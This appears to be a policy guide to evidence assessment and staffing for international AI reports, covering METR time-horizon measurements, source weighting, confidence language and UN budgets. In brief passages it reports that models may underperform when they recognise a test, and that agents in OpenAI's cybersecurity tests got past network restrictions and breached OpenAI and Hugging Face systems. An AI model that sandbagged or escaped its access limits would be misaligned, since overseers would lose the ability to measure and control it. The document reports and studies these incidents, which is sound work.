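AI systems can complete increasingly long software tasks, and this finding is a good example to follow through these steps. Most of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR fits a curve to a system's results to estimate its "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time.

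### Finding studies and deciding which count

How a question is framed can change the answer several-fold. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. METR's measure had already passed two hours in August 2025. Both figures can be right, since a system that fails half of the two-hour tasks may rarely fail the half-hour ones. The technical team can explain the difference, but the experts must decide how reliable a system has to be before they tell governments that it can do a task.

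A search limited to journals would miss most of the evidence on this question. METR, for example, publishes its measurements on its own website. It may test a model only some time after release, or not at all, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The search log should therefore list important models that nobody outside the developer has tested.

Checks on METR's work are even more scattered. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a preprint released before peer review, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans would change the trend.

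Whether a post like that belongs in an international assessment depends on the inclusion rules. Public health assessors can score evidence with an established system called GRADE, but the Safety Report's writers have no equivalent. Bommasani explains that they choose sources for their originality, their impact, and their openness about methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. The LessWrong post has had little impact, but its author published the code and named a possible bias that the analysis could not test. A technical team could rerun the code in a day or two, and the experts could then reasonably cite the post as a check on METR's figures.

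The UN Panel also cites preprints and journal articles. Its critics have asked it to publish how it assesses evidence. A one-page list of rules for which sources it includes would be a good start.

### Evidence from the companies under assessment

The only detailed evidence about a new AI model is often its system card, a document in which the developer describes its own tests and safeguards. The Safety Report marks many company sources with an asterisk. Its table of AI systems, for example, marks the sources for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro but not the source for Apertus, a Swiss university project. The source for AlphaFold 3 is also unmarked, although Google DeepMind helped develop that system, so a missing asterisk does not prove that a source is independent. The UN Panel lists company documents among its other references without marking them.

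The two reports also attribute claims differently. On cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues write that "security analyses by AI companies indicate" that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI. The executive summary of the United Nations report says that people "have been documented" using AI in attacks, without identifying who documented it. Naming the source takes only a few more words and lets readers judge it.

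In their July critique of the UN report, Tucker and colleagues accuse the Panel of inconsistency. The Panel warns that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, so assurance depends on the developers' goodwill. But the critics argue that the Panel's own claims about AI capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. Their examples are benchmark scores (results on standardised tests) and the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete.

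The benchmark scores and the doubling time are not very good examples of self-assessment. The Panel took the scores from Epoch AI, a research group, and Scale AI, a data company, and the doubling time from METR. None of the three was grading a frontier model of its own. The Panel can also consistently warn that a source is weak and still use it when there is nothing better, as long as readers know. But the critics are right that the Panel did not explain how it corrects for the weakness. A list of references cannot show how close a testing organisation is to the companies whose models it tests.

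The technical team could fix this by recording, for each source, who did the work, who paid for it, whose data it used, and who granted access to the model. Recording whose data each source used matters because several sources can rely on the same data. Fithian and ErnestScribbler both re-analysed METR's results, so their work tests METR's calculations but adds no new measurements of AI systems.

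The experts also need a rule for what company evidence can support. A system card is a good source for what a company tested and decided, but a weak one for whether a model is safe. Claims of safety should have independent support or at least a phrase such as "the company reported". Companies' admissions of danger are usually more believable than their assurances, because admissions invite regulation, but they can still be self-serving. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that companies' accounts of startling machine behaviour also help to hype their products.

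### Withdrawn models and solved tests

According to the first of these critiques, a US export-control order in June 2026 forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. Outside researchers could not have repeated a test of either model during that time. Companies also retire older models permanently, after which nobody can repeat published tests on them.

Even the organisation that runs a test cannot always compare its results across versions. When METR (2026) introduced a new version of its test suite, it could not compare growth under the two versions over the whole period since 2019 because it had not re-estimated all the earlier results.

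A technical team can save a copy of every web page and system card it cites, and record the exact model version, the date, the tools the model had and the number of attempts. If a test can no longer be repeated, the experts can still cite it as a record of what one system did, but they should be much more cautious about basing a general claim on it.

Benchmarks, by contrast, lose their value when the leading models all score so high that the results barely distinguish them. The UN Panel reports that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Test designers can write harder questions and keep them private so that models cannot memorise the answers, but outsiders then cannot check whether the questions are any good.

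Both AI reports also warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities could therefore mean that the model lacks them or that it performed below its ability. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that pre-release tests do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. They address it partly by listing the gaps in the evidence in each section. The UN Panel suggests tracking how systems behave after release, although there is no common standard for this yet.

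Weighing a source means judging how well it supports a particular claim, and METR's work supports some claims much better than others. By January 2026, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra works at METR but advises against taking the specific number literally.

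The growth rate is more reliable. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but this hardly changed the trend because it affected every model in roughly the same way. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks.

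### When the experts disagree

IPCC authors settle disagreements through repeated discussion, without a vote. If they still cannot agree, Bommasani explains, the report can describe the competing interpretations and use standard terms to show how uncertain the finding is. In an AI assessment, the technical team can help by finding out exactly what the authors disagree about.

The UN Panel cites an American study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, and Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or pay. The Panel treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. But the American figure covers only young workers, and the Panel mentions no such limit on the Danish data, so some of the difference may be due to age.

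Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the claim in two. They report no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in certain occupations. Experts who disagree about AI and jobs in general could probably agree on both findings. A staff member who had compared the ages, occupations and countries could have suggested the split to the UN Panel's working group.

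Some disagreements will remain after this process because the experts make different assumptions about the future. The text should then include each view, the reasons for it, and roughly how many experts hold it.

### Stating confidence

IPCC authors use two scales to show how certain they are. The first expresses confidence in a finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high, depending on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. The second gives the probability of an outcome, for findings with enough evidence to support one. Its main terms are:

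| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Some of the bands overlap, so anything very likely is also likely, and authors should choose the narrowest term they can justify.

Ordinary words are much harder to interpret. The UN Panel writes that AI-assisted literature screening "may have" cut workloads by roughly 60% in some research settings, which could mean that the Panel is almost sure or that it has one doubtful study. Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that by 2030 AI progress could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, a range that covers nearly every possible outcome.

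With the evidence available in December 2026, an IPCC-style version of the UN report's finding that task lengths double every four to seven months could read:

> The length of software tasks that leading AI systems complete half the time has *very likely* doubled at least once every seven months, on average, since January 2025 (*medium confidence*). Estimates for individual systems could be wrong by a factor of two or more (*high confidence*).

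"Very likely" is justified because the claim holds even under pessimistic assumptions. METR's estimate for January 2025 was about 40 minutes. Suppose the true figure was 80 minutes, and the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was only 5.3 hours, the bottom of its range. The length would still have quadrupled in 13 months, doubling every six and a half months. METR's later measurements show even faster growth.

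Confidence is only medium because the measurements come from one organisation and most of the human times for the longest tasks are estimates. Confidence in the second sentence should be high because several checks agree. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, for example, if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Staff can do this arithmetic, but the experts have to choose the wording and defend it.

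Probabilities work less well for catastrophic risks. In nuclear engineering, analysts can list the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the chance of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to explain why this is difficult for AI. General-purpose systems can fail in too many ways to list, there are few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic scenarios, and it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates from specialists. For these risks, an assessment should state how confident its writers are in each step of the argument and omit any overall probability they cannot support. They might have high confidence that models sometimes break safety instructions, but low confidence about how often this would lead to serious harm.

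### How quickly a finished text goes out of date

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that task lengths were doubling about every 3.6 months. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table applies this formula to an annual report published two months after its evidence cut-off, using METR's latest figure and both ends of the UN report's range.

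| Doubling time | Growth in the two months before publication | Growth over a 12-month cycle | Growth from the cut-off to the next edition, 14 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.5-fold | 10-fold | 15-fold |
| 4 months | 1.4-fold | 8-fold | 11-fold |
| 7 months | 1.2-fold | 3.3-fold | 4-fold |

The 2026 Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025, which left a gap of about two months before its own publication. The UN Panel's gap was closer to one month. Publishing more often helps much more than shortening this gap. At the fastest rate, cutting the gap from two months to one would reduce the growth a reader has missed by the end of the cycle from 15-fold to 12-fold. Publishing every six months with the same two-month gap would reduce it to less than fivefold. Short papers such as the Safety Report's Key Updates can provide these more frequent updates for the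 findings that change fastest.

These multiples measure task length, which is only a rough guide to ability. Fithian found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend also comes mostly from software work. The multiples therefore do not show how out of date a year-old chapter on mental health is.

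Forecasts can become outdated quickly. In July 2026 the UN Panel wrote that, if the trend continued, AI agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. By November, METR was measuring time horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks.

Evidence about harm arrives much more slowly than evidence about capabilities, because researchers can study a system's effects only after people have used it. Both AI reports call this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in a policy that does not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. An assessment cannot remove this dilemma, but it can identify which gaps in the evidence more research could soon close and which are likely to remain when governments have to decide.

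The secretariat can also set different cut-off dates for different chapters. A chapter on employment could close to new studies three months before publication with little loss, which would give reviewers more time. A chapter on capabilities could stay open until the last few weeks. After the cut-off, the secretariat should keep a list of late studies, and the experts should admit one only if it would change a main finding. If an important result appears even later, the chair can add a signed note, as Bengio did in the first full edition.

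The team should not rush to revise the text after every new result, because rewriting it each time a noisy estimate moved would confuse readers. In January 2026, for example, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was about 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards, and by March Cotra considered the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. In November, METR measured 27 hours, which was close to the original forecast, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

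After publication, the team should fix any number that was wrong when the report came out, and date the correction. If a number was right at the time but newer models have made it out of date, the team should leave the old text in place and link to an update. Readers can then distinguish the experts' mistakes from later developments.

### A UN brief written within weeks

The UN Panel completed most of these steps in a few weeks for its first thematic brief. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed restrictions on their network access. They compromised parts of the systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed their individual actions. The Panel published its brief on 21 September, seven to twelve weeks after the Hugging Face breach in July.

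The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. Both companies had reasons to care how the incident looked, so the Panel needed METR's report, which came out in August. Without it, the Panel would have had to wait or rely mainly on the companies' accounts.

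The brief is an "advance unedited version", a UN label for a document released before the organisation's editors have finished with it. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reports that the Panel published it this way so that world leaders could have it during the General Assembly's High-level Week. Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days later. The label does not show whether outside specialists have checked the science, and neither the brief's web page nor its press release mentions any outside review.

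The Panel handled uncertainty well in some respects. It separated what happened in the incident from what more capable agents might do, and it did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It also promised to post updated versions at the same link and keep the earlier ones available, and other assessments should do the same.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was less careful in its press release, which announced that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Xinhua put a version of this phrase in its headline. One quotation in the release also contains the same sentence twice, another sign of haste. Journalists and busy officials may read nothing else, so a press release should go through the same checks as the main text.

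In their October article, Tucker and colleagues question why the Panel chose this incident for its first brief and why it treated the incident mainly as a problem with AI agents. They see a familiar failure of security and corporate oversight, for which the companies should be liable. The press release does give neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and the brief discusses liability. The experts decide which question to address, but they could easily have included a short explanation of why they chose this one.

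The article's criticism of the brief's language is more convincing. The Panel explains that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. But the brief also compares the agents' written reasoning to a human psychological pattern and describes agents as having "willingly" taken a risk. Drafters could avoid this by describing what the agents did first and putting any interpretation in a separate sentence, with a confidence level.

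A rapid brief will never get an eight-week review, but it is short enough for two or three outside specialists to read in a few days. The Panel could name these reviewers on the front page. At least one of them should be likely to dislike the brief's framing.

### Using AI to search and draft

A secretariat with few staff will want AI tools to do some of this work. The UN Panel's figure of a roughly 60% saving on screening is encouraging but does not show how many relevant studies the tools missed. Error rates from medical journals would be a poor guide because much of the AI literature consists of preprints, system cards and blog posts. A secretariat therefore has to measure its tool's error rate on its own material.

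If a search finds 10,000 documents and a person needs a minute to screen each one, screening them all takes 167 hours. A tool that discards 6,000 of them saves 100 hours. Staff can then check a random 300 of the discarded documents in five hours. If none of the 300 is relevant, they can be about 95% confident that the tool wrongly discarded less than 1% of the 6,000, though that could still mean almost 60 relevant studies. To lower the limit to 0.1%, they would have to check around 3,000 documents, which would take half of the time saved.

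The tool may also miss some kinds of study more than others. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data, so a screening tool could discard good work from the countries that already feel left out. Staff should take separate samples by language and type of document. They should also ask the experts for fifty or a hundred studies that any competent search should find, and check that the tool keeps them.

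Drafting errors are harder to notice. As the UN Panel points out, language models produce fluent text more easily than factual text, and readers often take a confident tone as a sign of reliability. An AI-written paragraph may cite a real paper for a finding that is not in it. The only dependable check is to open the source and compare it with the claim. Checking the 1,451 references in the 2026 Safety Report at fifteen minutes each would take one person about nine weeks. A second AI tool could do a first pass, but a person should check every number and every main finding.

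AI tools also create a conflict of interest, because the companies that make the best ones are among those the report assesses. A secretariat should use tools from at least two developers for any passage about a particular company, and keep confidential drafts out of services it does not control. It also needs a backup, because an 18-day suspension like the one in June would have taken more than a seventh of the seventeen weeks the UN Panel had for its first report.

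Readers should know where staff used these tools. ErnestScribbler's post opens with a short statement that AI wrote practically all of the code and the author wrote all of the post. A secretariat could publish a similar note for each chapter, naming the tools and giving the error rates from its own checks.

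## Recruiting, paying and keeping technical staff

Intergovernmental bodies can keep scarce technical experts for decades, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have done. The UN Secretariat probably cannot currently do this for AI, at least not from its regular budget, which member states must fund. It could keep a few specialists to commission and check work, but most of a technical team would need another employer and several years of guaranteed funding. The UN has very few posts for this work and often lacks the cash to fill them. Pay is also an obstacle, but a smaller one than it looks.

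### The people an annual report needs

A support team has to read AI research critically but doesn't have to build frontier models. This makes recruitment easier, because AI companies pay most for people who can train models. The table shows one plausible team of twelve.

| Role | People | Why the report needs them | Who else hires them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the team | 1 | Sets priorities and deals with the experts who sign the report | National institutes, think tanks |
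| AI evaluation specialists | 4 | Judge whether a test of a model supports a claim | AI companies, national institutes, testing nonprofits |
| Statistician | 1 | Checks error ranges and trends | Almost everyone |
| Cybersecurity and biology specialists | 2 | Weigh evidence on attacks and weapons | Governments, security firms, AI companies |
| Economist | 1 | Compares studies of jobs and productivity | Universities, central banks |
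| Writer-editors | 2 | Make the text clear to officials without changing its meaning | Think tanks, journals, AI companies |
| Search engineer | 1 | Runs literature searches and measures what the tools miss | Any technology company |

Evaluation specialists would be the hardest to find. They need to be able to explain, for example, why two tests of the same model gave different scores. Most people with this skill work for a company, a national institute or a small nonprofit such as METR.

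### What four employers pay

The next table compares pay for an evaluation specialist with about seven years' experience. The figures are approximate, based on UN and university salary scales and job adverts from 2025. Company pay has probably risen since.

| Employer | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| UN Secretariat, New York, grade P-4 | $140,000–180,000, free of income tax for most staff |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | £85,000–135,000 before tax |
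| British university, research fellow | £40,000–60,000 before tax |
| Leading AI company, San Francisco | $300,000–500,000 before tax, plus shares |

UN pay compares surprisingly well with AISI's. A researcher on £110,000 in London takes home a little over £70,000, or less than $100,000. New York is expensive, but UN pay is clearly high enough to attract someone who would consider a national institute.

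The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, while the UN Panel's first report had three drafters. AISI can offer its researchers access to leading models before release, priority use of British public supercomputers, and many colleagues who do similar work. A UN drafter gets none of these. The UN can instead offer a chance to influence a report that goes to every government, which will appeal to some people for a few years.

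No public employer can match what AI companies pay. But the Safety Report attracted 33 writers for its 2026 edition on a small budget, so some capable people will accept less money for work they think matters. They are much less likely to do so if the job may not last.

### How UN rules narrow the field

UN grades depend heavily on years of experience. A P-4 post normally requires an advanced degree and at least seven years of relevant work, a P-3 post five years, and a P-2 post two. These rules suit fields where expertise builds up slowly, but in AI, some of the people who best understand the newest systems finished their degrees recently or are still studying. The PhD student who co-wrote the 2026 Safety Report's section on current capabilities might struggle to qualify for a post above P-2.

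P-2 posts are further restricted because the UN normally fills those in its regular budget through an examination for young professionals, open mainly to people from countries with too few staff in the Secretariat. In the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), the Secretary-General proposed downgrading one post at ODET, the office that coordinates the Panel's secretariat, from P-3 to P-2. The downgrade would save a little money but rule out many of the people the Panel might want.

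Geography also affects hiring at other grades, because the UN has a target range for the number of staff from each member state and managers are under pressure to help meet it. The number of under-represented states fell from 28 to 26 between August 2024 and August 2026, according to Global Issues' *'Need for UN has never been greater,' UN chief says* (2026). AI researchers are concentrated in a few countries, so the strongest candidate's nationality will often count against them. But the pressure has some value, because a team made up entirely of Americans and Britons would probably miss research in other languages, and many governments would trust it less.

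Hiring is slow. The UN aims to select someone within 120 days of advertising a post, but often takes longer. The successful candidate then has to give notice, get a visa and move. It is fair to assume that six months will pass between one person leaving and the next arriving, and a PhD graduate with an offer from a company may not wait that long.

A manager can hire faster with temporary positions, but the General Assembly wants as few of these as possible. According to the introduction to the United Nations budget proposal for 2026, they are for short peaks in workload, and the Secretary-General must justify any that last more than 729 days. Some had lasted at least ten years, and he proposed turning those into regular posts. A specialist could therefore spend years doing ongoing work in a temporary position.

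### The cash shortage and the UN80 cuts

The UN has been shrinking since the Secretary-General, António Guterres, launched the UN80 reform programme in March 2025. That September he cut his budget proposal for 2026 to $3.24 billion, 15.1% below the 2025 level, with 18.8% fewer posts. He warned governments of a "race to bankruptcy" when he presented it (Mishra, 2025, *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget*). Governments argued about the staff cuts until 30 December, according to IISD, then adopted a budget of $3.45 billion. Two days later the UN abolished about 2,900 posts.

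Regular-budget post losses had reached 3,116 by October 2026. Guterres proposed a further cut of 1.2% for 2027, along with downgrading 14 senior positions and moving more posts to cheaper cities, mainly Nairobi.

Besides the cuts, governments do not pay the UN all they owe. Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026) puts unpaid dues at more than $6.5 billion in September 2026. The United States owed about $4.2 billion of this even after paying $827 million that month, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary by a financial controller. A year earlier, the UN had borrowed $250 million from its own reserve to cover one month's payroll.

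An accounting rule made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to credit unspent money back to governments, including money they had never paid in. The General Assembly changed the rule on 30 June 2026, as Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) reports. The change helps, but Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) found that severe problems remained, since the change does not make governments pay on time.

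The shortage can leave an approved post for an AI specialist empty. The UN froze hiring in 2025, and a delegation on one of its committees asked how long the freeze would last (United Nations, 2025). In July 2026 an official in Geneva offered some relief, but Swissinfo's *Pressure eased on UN layoffs, official says in Geneva* (2026) describes it as only "for the time being", which would not do much to reassure a candidate with other offers.

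ODET has done better than most of the Secretariat. The table shows the regular budgets the Secretary-General proposed for it. The Assembly approved a somewhat larger budget for the whole UN than he requested in his revised proposal, so ODET may have received a little more than the table shows.

| ODET | 2025, approved | 2026, first proposal | 2026, revised proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 6 | 9 | 8 |
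| Total budget | $1,623,200 | $1,898,500 | $1,611,800 |
| Consultants | $105,900 | $40,200 | $0 |
| Staff travel | $133,100 | $133,100 | $38,100 |

ODET clearly had some protection, since it gained two posts while the Secretariat was losing nearly a fifth of its posts. But ODET's eight posts have to cover all its work on digital policy, not just the Panel. One is for its head and three are at P-2, which leaves four at the grades where an experienced specialist would normally enter. The cut to consultants may hurt the Panel more than one would expect from the post numbers, because a short consultancy is the easiest way to get a specialist to check a chapter.

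Governments had already refused ODET a larger staff. In late 2024 the Secretary-General asked for ten new posts, two of them for policy research. The Assembly's budget advisers recommended against all ten and called for a phased approach, and governments followed their advice, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. They wanted a clearer account of how ODET's work would differ from that of other UN bodies, a reasonable request since several of those bodies already work on AI.

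Other new UN mandates have fared worse. Governments adopted a declaration on future generations at the same 2024 summit where they agreed to create the Panel. The Secretary-General planned an office of five people, costing about $1.1 million a year, to carry out the declaration. His revised budget included no money for the office, and he promised to use "existing capacities" instead.

The cuts also affect the free services that make the UN an attractive host. Its conference department, which helped with the Panel's first report, stood to lose 255 posts under the revised proposal and expected backlogs and reduced services. A secretariat that needs a report in six languages by a fixed date should allow for delays or budget for outside translators.

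### How the two reports pay their staff

The UN Panel has no budget of its own. There appears to be no public estimate of what its founding resolution would cost, presumably because governments told the Secretary-General to manage within existing resources. By contrast, when governments were about to create a 21-member panel on the effects of nuclear war in 2024, the Secretariat issued a formal cost statement, the United Nations' *Nuclear war effects and scientific research*. The United Nations committee's decision put the extra costs for 2025 at only $61,400, to be met from existing budgets if possible. A published estimate therefore doesn't guarantee funding, but it at least lets governments see the cost of what they are requesting.

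The AI Panel's staff therefore depend on ODET's regular budget, loans from other UN bodies, and donors. The United Nations thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation, for money and help in kind, and acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without them, but it does not give amounts. The resolution requires voluntary contributions to be public, and naming the donors is the minimum that could meet this requirement.

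Some of the donors' money probably pays for staff. The report credits nine people from ODET, one more than the revised budget would have funded for the whole office. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* also says ODET relies heavily on voluntary funding and has only a handful of secure posts.

Voluntary funding can fall faster than regular funding. The UN refugee agency, which relies almost entirely on voluntary funding, had 16,126 budgeted posts in 2025, 12,051 in 2026 and 8,540 for 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UNHCR to face major budget, staff cuts* (2026). This 47% fall in two years is far larger than the cut to the Secretariat's regular budget. The Panel is so much smaller that a single generous donor could keep it going, but losing one could also halve its staff.

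The first budget proposal for 2026 included three extra posts for ODET, two at P-4 and one at P-3, for $326,900. The UN assumes that a new post will be empty for half of its first year, so the full-year cost was probably about $218,000 per post, including benefits. A proper team of twelve such posts would cost $2.6 million a year, $1 million more than ODET's entire regular budget.

The Safety Report, by contrast, has a host that could easily afford it. AISI has £66 million a year, more than fifty times ODET's regular budget. DSIT's £720,000 contract with Mila for the writers of the 2026 edition equalled about 1% of that. Nine AISI staff also worked in the secretariat, fewer than one in ten of AISI's technical staff even if all nine had technical jobs.

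Most of the others test models and do research. On its website, AISI describes its work as testing AI systems, informing policymakers and developing solutions, and does not mention the Safety Report. Not all of AISI's 100 technical staff are therefore available to gather evidence for Bengio. AISI could move five of them to the report without much damage to its other work, but only if its managers thought the report was worth it.

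### How many desks are empty

Turnover and slow hiring can be combined in a simple formula. Suppose each person stays in a post for *T* years and the employer takes *v* years to replace them. One full cycle lasts *T* + *v* years, and the post is empty for *v* of them. The average share of posts that are vacant is therefore

*v* / (*T* + *v*).

If staff stay for 18 months and each replacement takes six months to hire, a post is vacant for 6 / (18 + 6), or a quarter, of the time. A team of twelve would have three vacancies on average, although its budget and organisation chart would show twelve people.

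New staff also need time to learn how the report works. If a newcomer contributes nothing for the first three months and works at full capacity after that, the useful share of each cycle is (*T* − 0.25) / (*T* + *v*), shown in the last column of the table.

| Twelve posts | Average stay | Time to refill | Empty posts | Hires per year | Fully useful staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 18 months | 6 months | 3.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
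| Reserve list | 18 months | 2 months | 1.2 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| Three-year terms | 3 years | 6 months | 1.7 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| Both | 3 years | 2 months | 0.6 | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| One-year hiring freeze at every departure | 18 months | 18 months | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

A reserve list of candidates who have already passed the selection process leaves fewer posts vacant than three-year terms do. But three-year terms produce a little more useful work for the report, because fewer people are learning the job. They also halve the number of recruitments, which matters in a small office where the head of the team has to read the applications. The UN already keeps lists of pre-approved candidates, though an AI list would need updating every few months because good candidates find other jobs.

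Under the freeze, twelve approved posts provide the work of five people. Neither a reserve list nor three-year terms could make up for that loss alone. An office that expects freezes would be better off with fewer posts and secure funding for each.

Averages also hide the risk to very small teams. If each of the UN Panel's three drafting posts were empty a quarter of the time, and the departures were unrelated, all three would be filled only 42% of the time. At least two would be empty about 16% of the time, or roughly two months a year. If those months came just before publication, the Panel's members would have to write most of the report themselves.

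However, staff often leave at the same time. If twelve people start three-year contracts on the same day, all twelve contracts will expire together. The Panel's members already have terms that end together in February 2029, and staff contracts ending then too would make the problem much worse. A secretariat can avoid this by giving a third of its first recruits two-year contracts, a third three-year contracts and a third four-year contracts.

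The formula applies to a team that already exists, and building one takes longer. If the UN fills new posts as slowly as it assumes in its budget, twelve posts that open in January will provide about six person-years of work by December. The first edition of an annual report would come out before the team was complete.

### How the atomic agency and the IMF keep their experts

The IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is the most encouraging example for an AI secretariat. It has about 2,500 staff and has kept a corps of inspectors and analysts since the Cold War. Yet most of its professionals can normally stay only seven years, so that knowledge stays fresh and jobs rotate among nationalities.

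If each post takes six months to refill, the formula implies that a seven-year limit would leave fewer than one post in twelve empty, even if everyone left at the limit. But the agency loses people when they are most experienced, and some specialists will not move a family to Vienna for a job with an end date.

Governments fill some of the gaps by lending the agency "cost-free experts", who work under its direction at their government's expense. The United States has run a support programme for the agency's inspections since 1977. These loans bring in skills the agency could not easily hire, but they come mostly from governments with money and nuclear industries.

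In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office warned that the agency faced a "looming human capital crisis" because many inspectors and managers were due to retire within five years. Most contracts were time-limited, but this had not prevented a wave of departures among staff who were allowed to stay longer. The departures turned out to be a serious management problem, but inspections continued.

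An AI secretariat would face more competition from private employers than a nuclear inspectorate does, since few of them will offer a nuclear inspector three times the salary. A good inspector's knowledge also lasts for years, whereas an AI specialist who stops doing research loses touch quickly, so some turnover would help an AI secretariat. Stays of three or four years would probably suit it better than seven, if people could return to research afterwards without damaging their careers.

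The IMF keeps its economists by offering them careers. It has roughly 3,000 staff, compares its salaries with those in finance and government, and recruits young economists through a special entry programme. It also earns income from lending and investments, so its job offers don't depend on member states paying their dues. A young economist can rise through several grades without leaving. At ODET, by contrast, the revised budget had one P-5 post for three people at P-4, so an ambitious specialist has an obvious reason to leave.

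The IMF kept good staff but still failed to give clear warning of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office blamed this partly on groupthink among staff who had similar training and found it hard to believe that a crisis would start in the richest economies. An AI secretariat that recruited everyone from the same few laboratories and safety organisations could develop the same problem, even if it kept its staff for years.

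The IAEA and the IMF show that intergovernmental bodies can keep experts, though neither has had to do quite what the UN Panel's secretariat must do. The IAEA has a task that governments consider essential and a staff large enough to absorb departures, and the IMF has its own income. The Panel does not yet have these advantages.

### Ways to fill the gap, and who gains from them

Each of the usual remedies moves some control over the staff to whoever pays or employs them.

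| Remedy | Main benefit | Main risk | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | Fast; costs the secretariat little | The lender can recall people | Governments and agencies with spare experts |
| Hosted unit | Access to a local research community | The host may withdraw | The host government |
| University contract | Flexible hiring; staff stay close to research | Ends with the contract | The university and its other funders |
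| Fellowships | Brings in recent graduates | High turnover by design | Whoever selects and pays the fellows |
| Pooled multi-year fund | Lets the secretariat offer longer contracts | Slow to set up | The largest donors, and the fund's managers |

Secondment is the quickest way to recruit technical staff, and national institutes have the right people to lend. But it would let those institutes see drafts early and influence who works on them. A secondee who expects to return to AISI, for instance, may also hesitate to criticise one of its tests.

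In the 1990s, governments lent more than a hundred military officers to the UN's peacekeeping department free of charge. Developing countries objected that richer ones were filling headquarters with their own people, and in 1997 the General Assembly restricted the practice to specialised skills that the UN lacked, for limited periods. An AI evaluation specialist might well qualify, but a secretariat that relied on seconded staff would invite the same objection. The developing countries' bloc is already worried about who influences the Panel.

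Hosted units have worked well for the IPCC, though the American withdrawal from one of them showed the danger of relying on a government. A university contract makes the staff less dependent on any government. It would also be cheaper than UN posts, judging by academic salaries, although the university would add its own overheads. But researchers build careers on original papers, and a contract for evidence synthesis gives them little time to write any. A good contract would reserve perhaps a day a week for their own research.

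One-year fellowships can provide much of a team's capacity if there are no gaps between fellows. Suppose twelve fellows each stay for a year, spend the first three months learning the job, and are replaced the day they leave. The team then has the equivalent of nine fully productive people, the same as the reserve-list case in the earlier table. However, almost everyone who worked on one edition would be gone by the next, so fellows need permanent colleagues who remember why the last report used a particular source.

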